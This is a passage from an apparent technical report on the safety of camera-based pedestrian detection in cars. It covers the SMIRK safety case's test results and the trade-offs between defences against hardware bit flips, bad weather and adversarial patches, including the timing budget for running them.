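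SMIRK did well in the driving tests. Borg and colleagues chose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car braked at the first possible moment in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two crashes, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h. With the dry-road figures used earlier, that car needs 29 m to stop, so no detector could have prevented the collision. The car never braked for a cube, a cone or any other simple shape.

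Some of the apparent errors depend on the definition of a correct box. The cage rejected every simple shape, so the 23 false positives that remained within 80 m were apparently boxes around real pedestrians that overlapped the labels too little to count as correct, and braking for these pedestrians would be right. Hoss names SMIRK as a safety case that relies on such counts, and warns that the counts can support safety claims only if the test defines them clearly.

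The SMIRK example shows that even a simple safety case takes a lot of work and can still leave out a lot. SMIRK's developers followed ISO 21448 and excluded attacks. Their tests also included no bit flips, and the conditions of use rule out darkness and dirt on the camera. A production car would need comparable evidence for each of these.

### Whether the defences fit together

Measurements of the safety cage show that a defence against one error can cause another. Several defences from earlier sections have similar side effects.

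| Measure | Intended benefit | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 instead of FP32 | Smaller errors from bit flips | Slightly larger losses from image noise |
| Setting out-of-range values to zero | Fewer silent errors | Wrong results on some unusual but valid images |
| Hard sigmoid instead of ReLU | Fewer errors from bit flips | Lower accuracy without faults |
| Removing patches | Fewer hidden pedestrians under attack | Some pedestrians without patches disappear |

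Checksums and error-correcting memory are easier to combine with other measures because they leave fault-free results unchanged. Their main side effects are delay and occasional restarts. Changing the network or its input image can invalidate earlier evidence. Engineers have to record the ranges for range restriction again after adversarial training, and recalculate patch certificates and the margins around bounding boxes after quantisation. It therefore makes sense to settle the network and its number format before measuring bounds and margins.

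Range restriction could also weaken some adversarial patches, since these, like hardware faults, tend to produce large values. But an attacker can optimise a pattern to stay within the limits. Training on noisy images could also make a detector more tolerant of small numerical errors, though this would not help with a value of 10³⁷.

Time is the tightest constraint on a small computer. At 30 frames per second, the system has 33.3 ms to process each frame. Suppose the detector takes 15 ms and all other steps take 5 ms. Checksums that add 25% and range checks that add 7.5% raise the detector's time to 20.2 ms. A wavelet patch filter that takes 8 ms brings the total to 33.2 ms. That leaves no time to repeat a failed calculation, or to run the detector on the unfiltered image in case the filter has hidden someone. On an INT8 chip, engineers could drop the range checks, but this would save only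 1.4 ms. The percentages come from different chips, so a real system could be faster or slower.

No study in the earlier sections tests defences against hardware faults, bad weather and adversarial patches together on one detector. The comparison of 61 detectors comes closest, but it measured robustness to attacks and image corruption without adding defences, and left out hardware faults.

A joint test would expose the finished detector, with every defence switched on, to each kind of corruption separately and then to the combinations most likely to occur. A soft error that lasts one frame will rarely coincide with an adversarial patch. But fog and a flipped weight can both last for a whole drive, and an attacker can wait until dark, when camera images are noisier.
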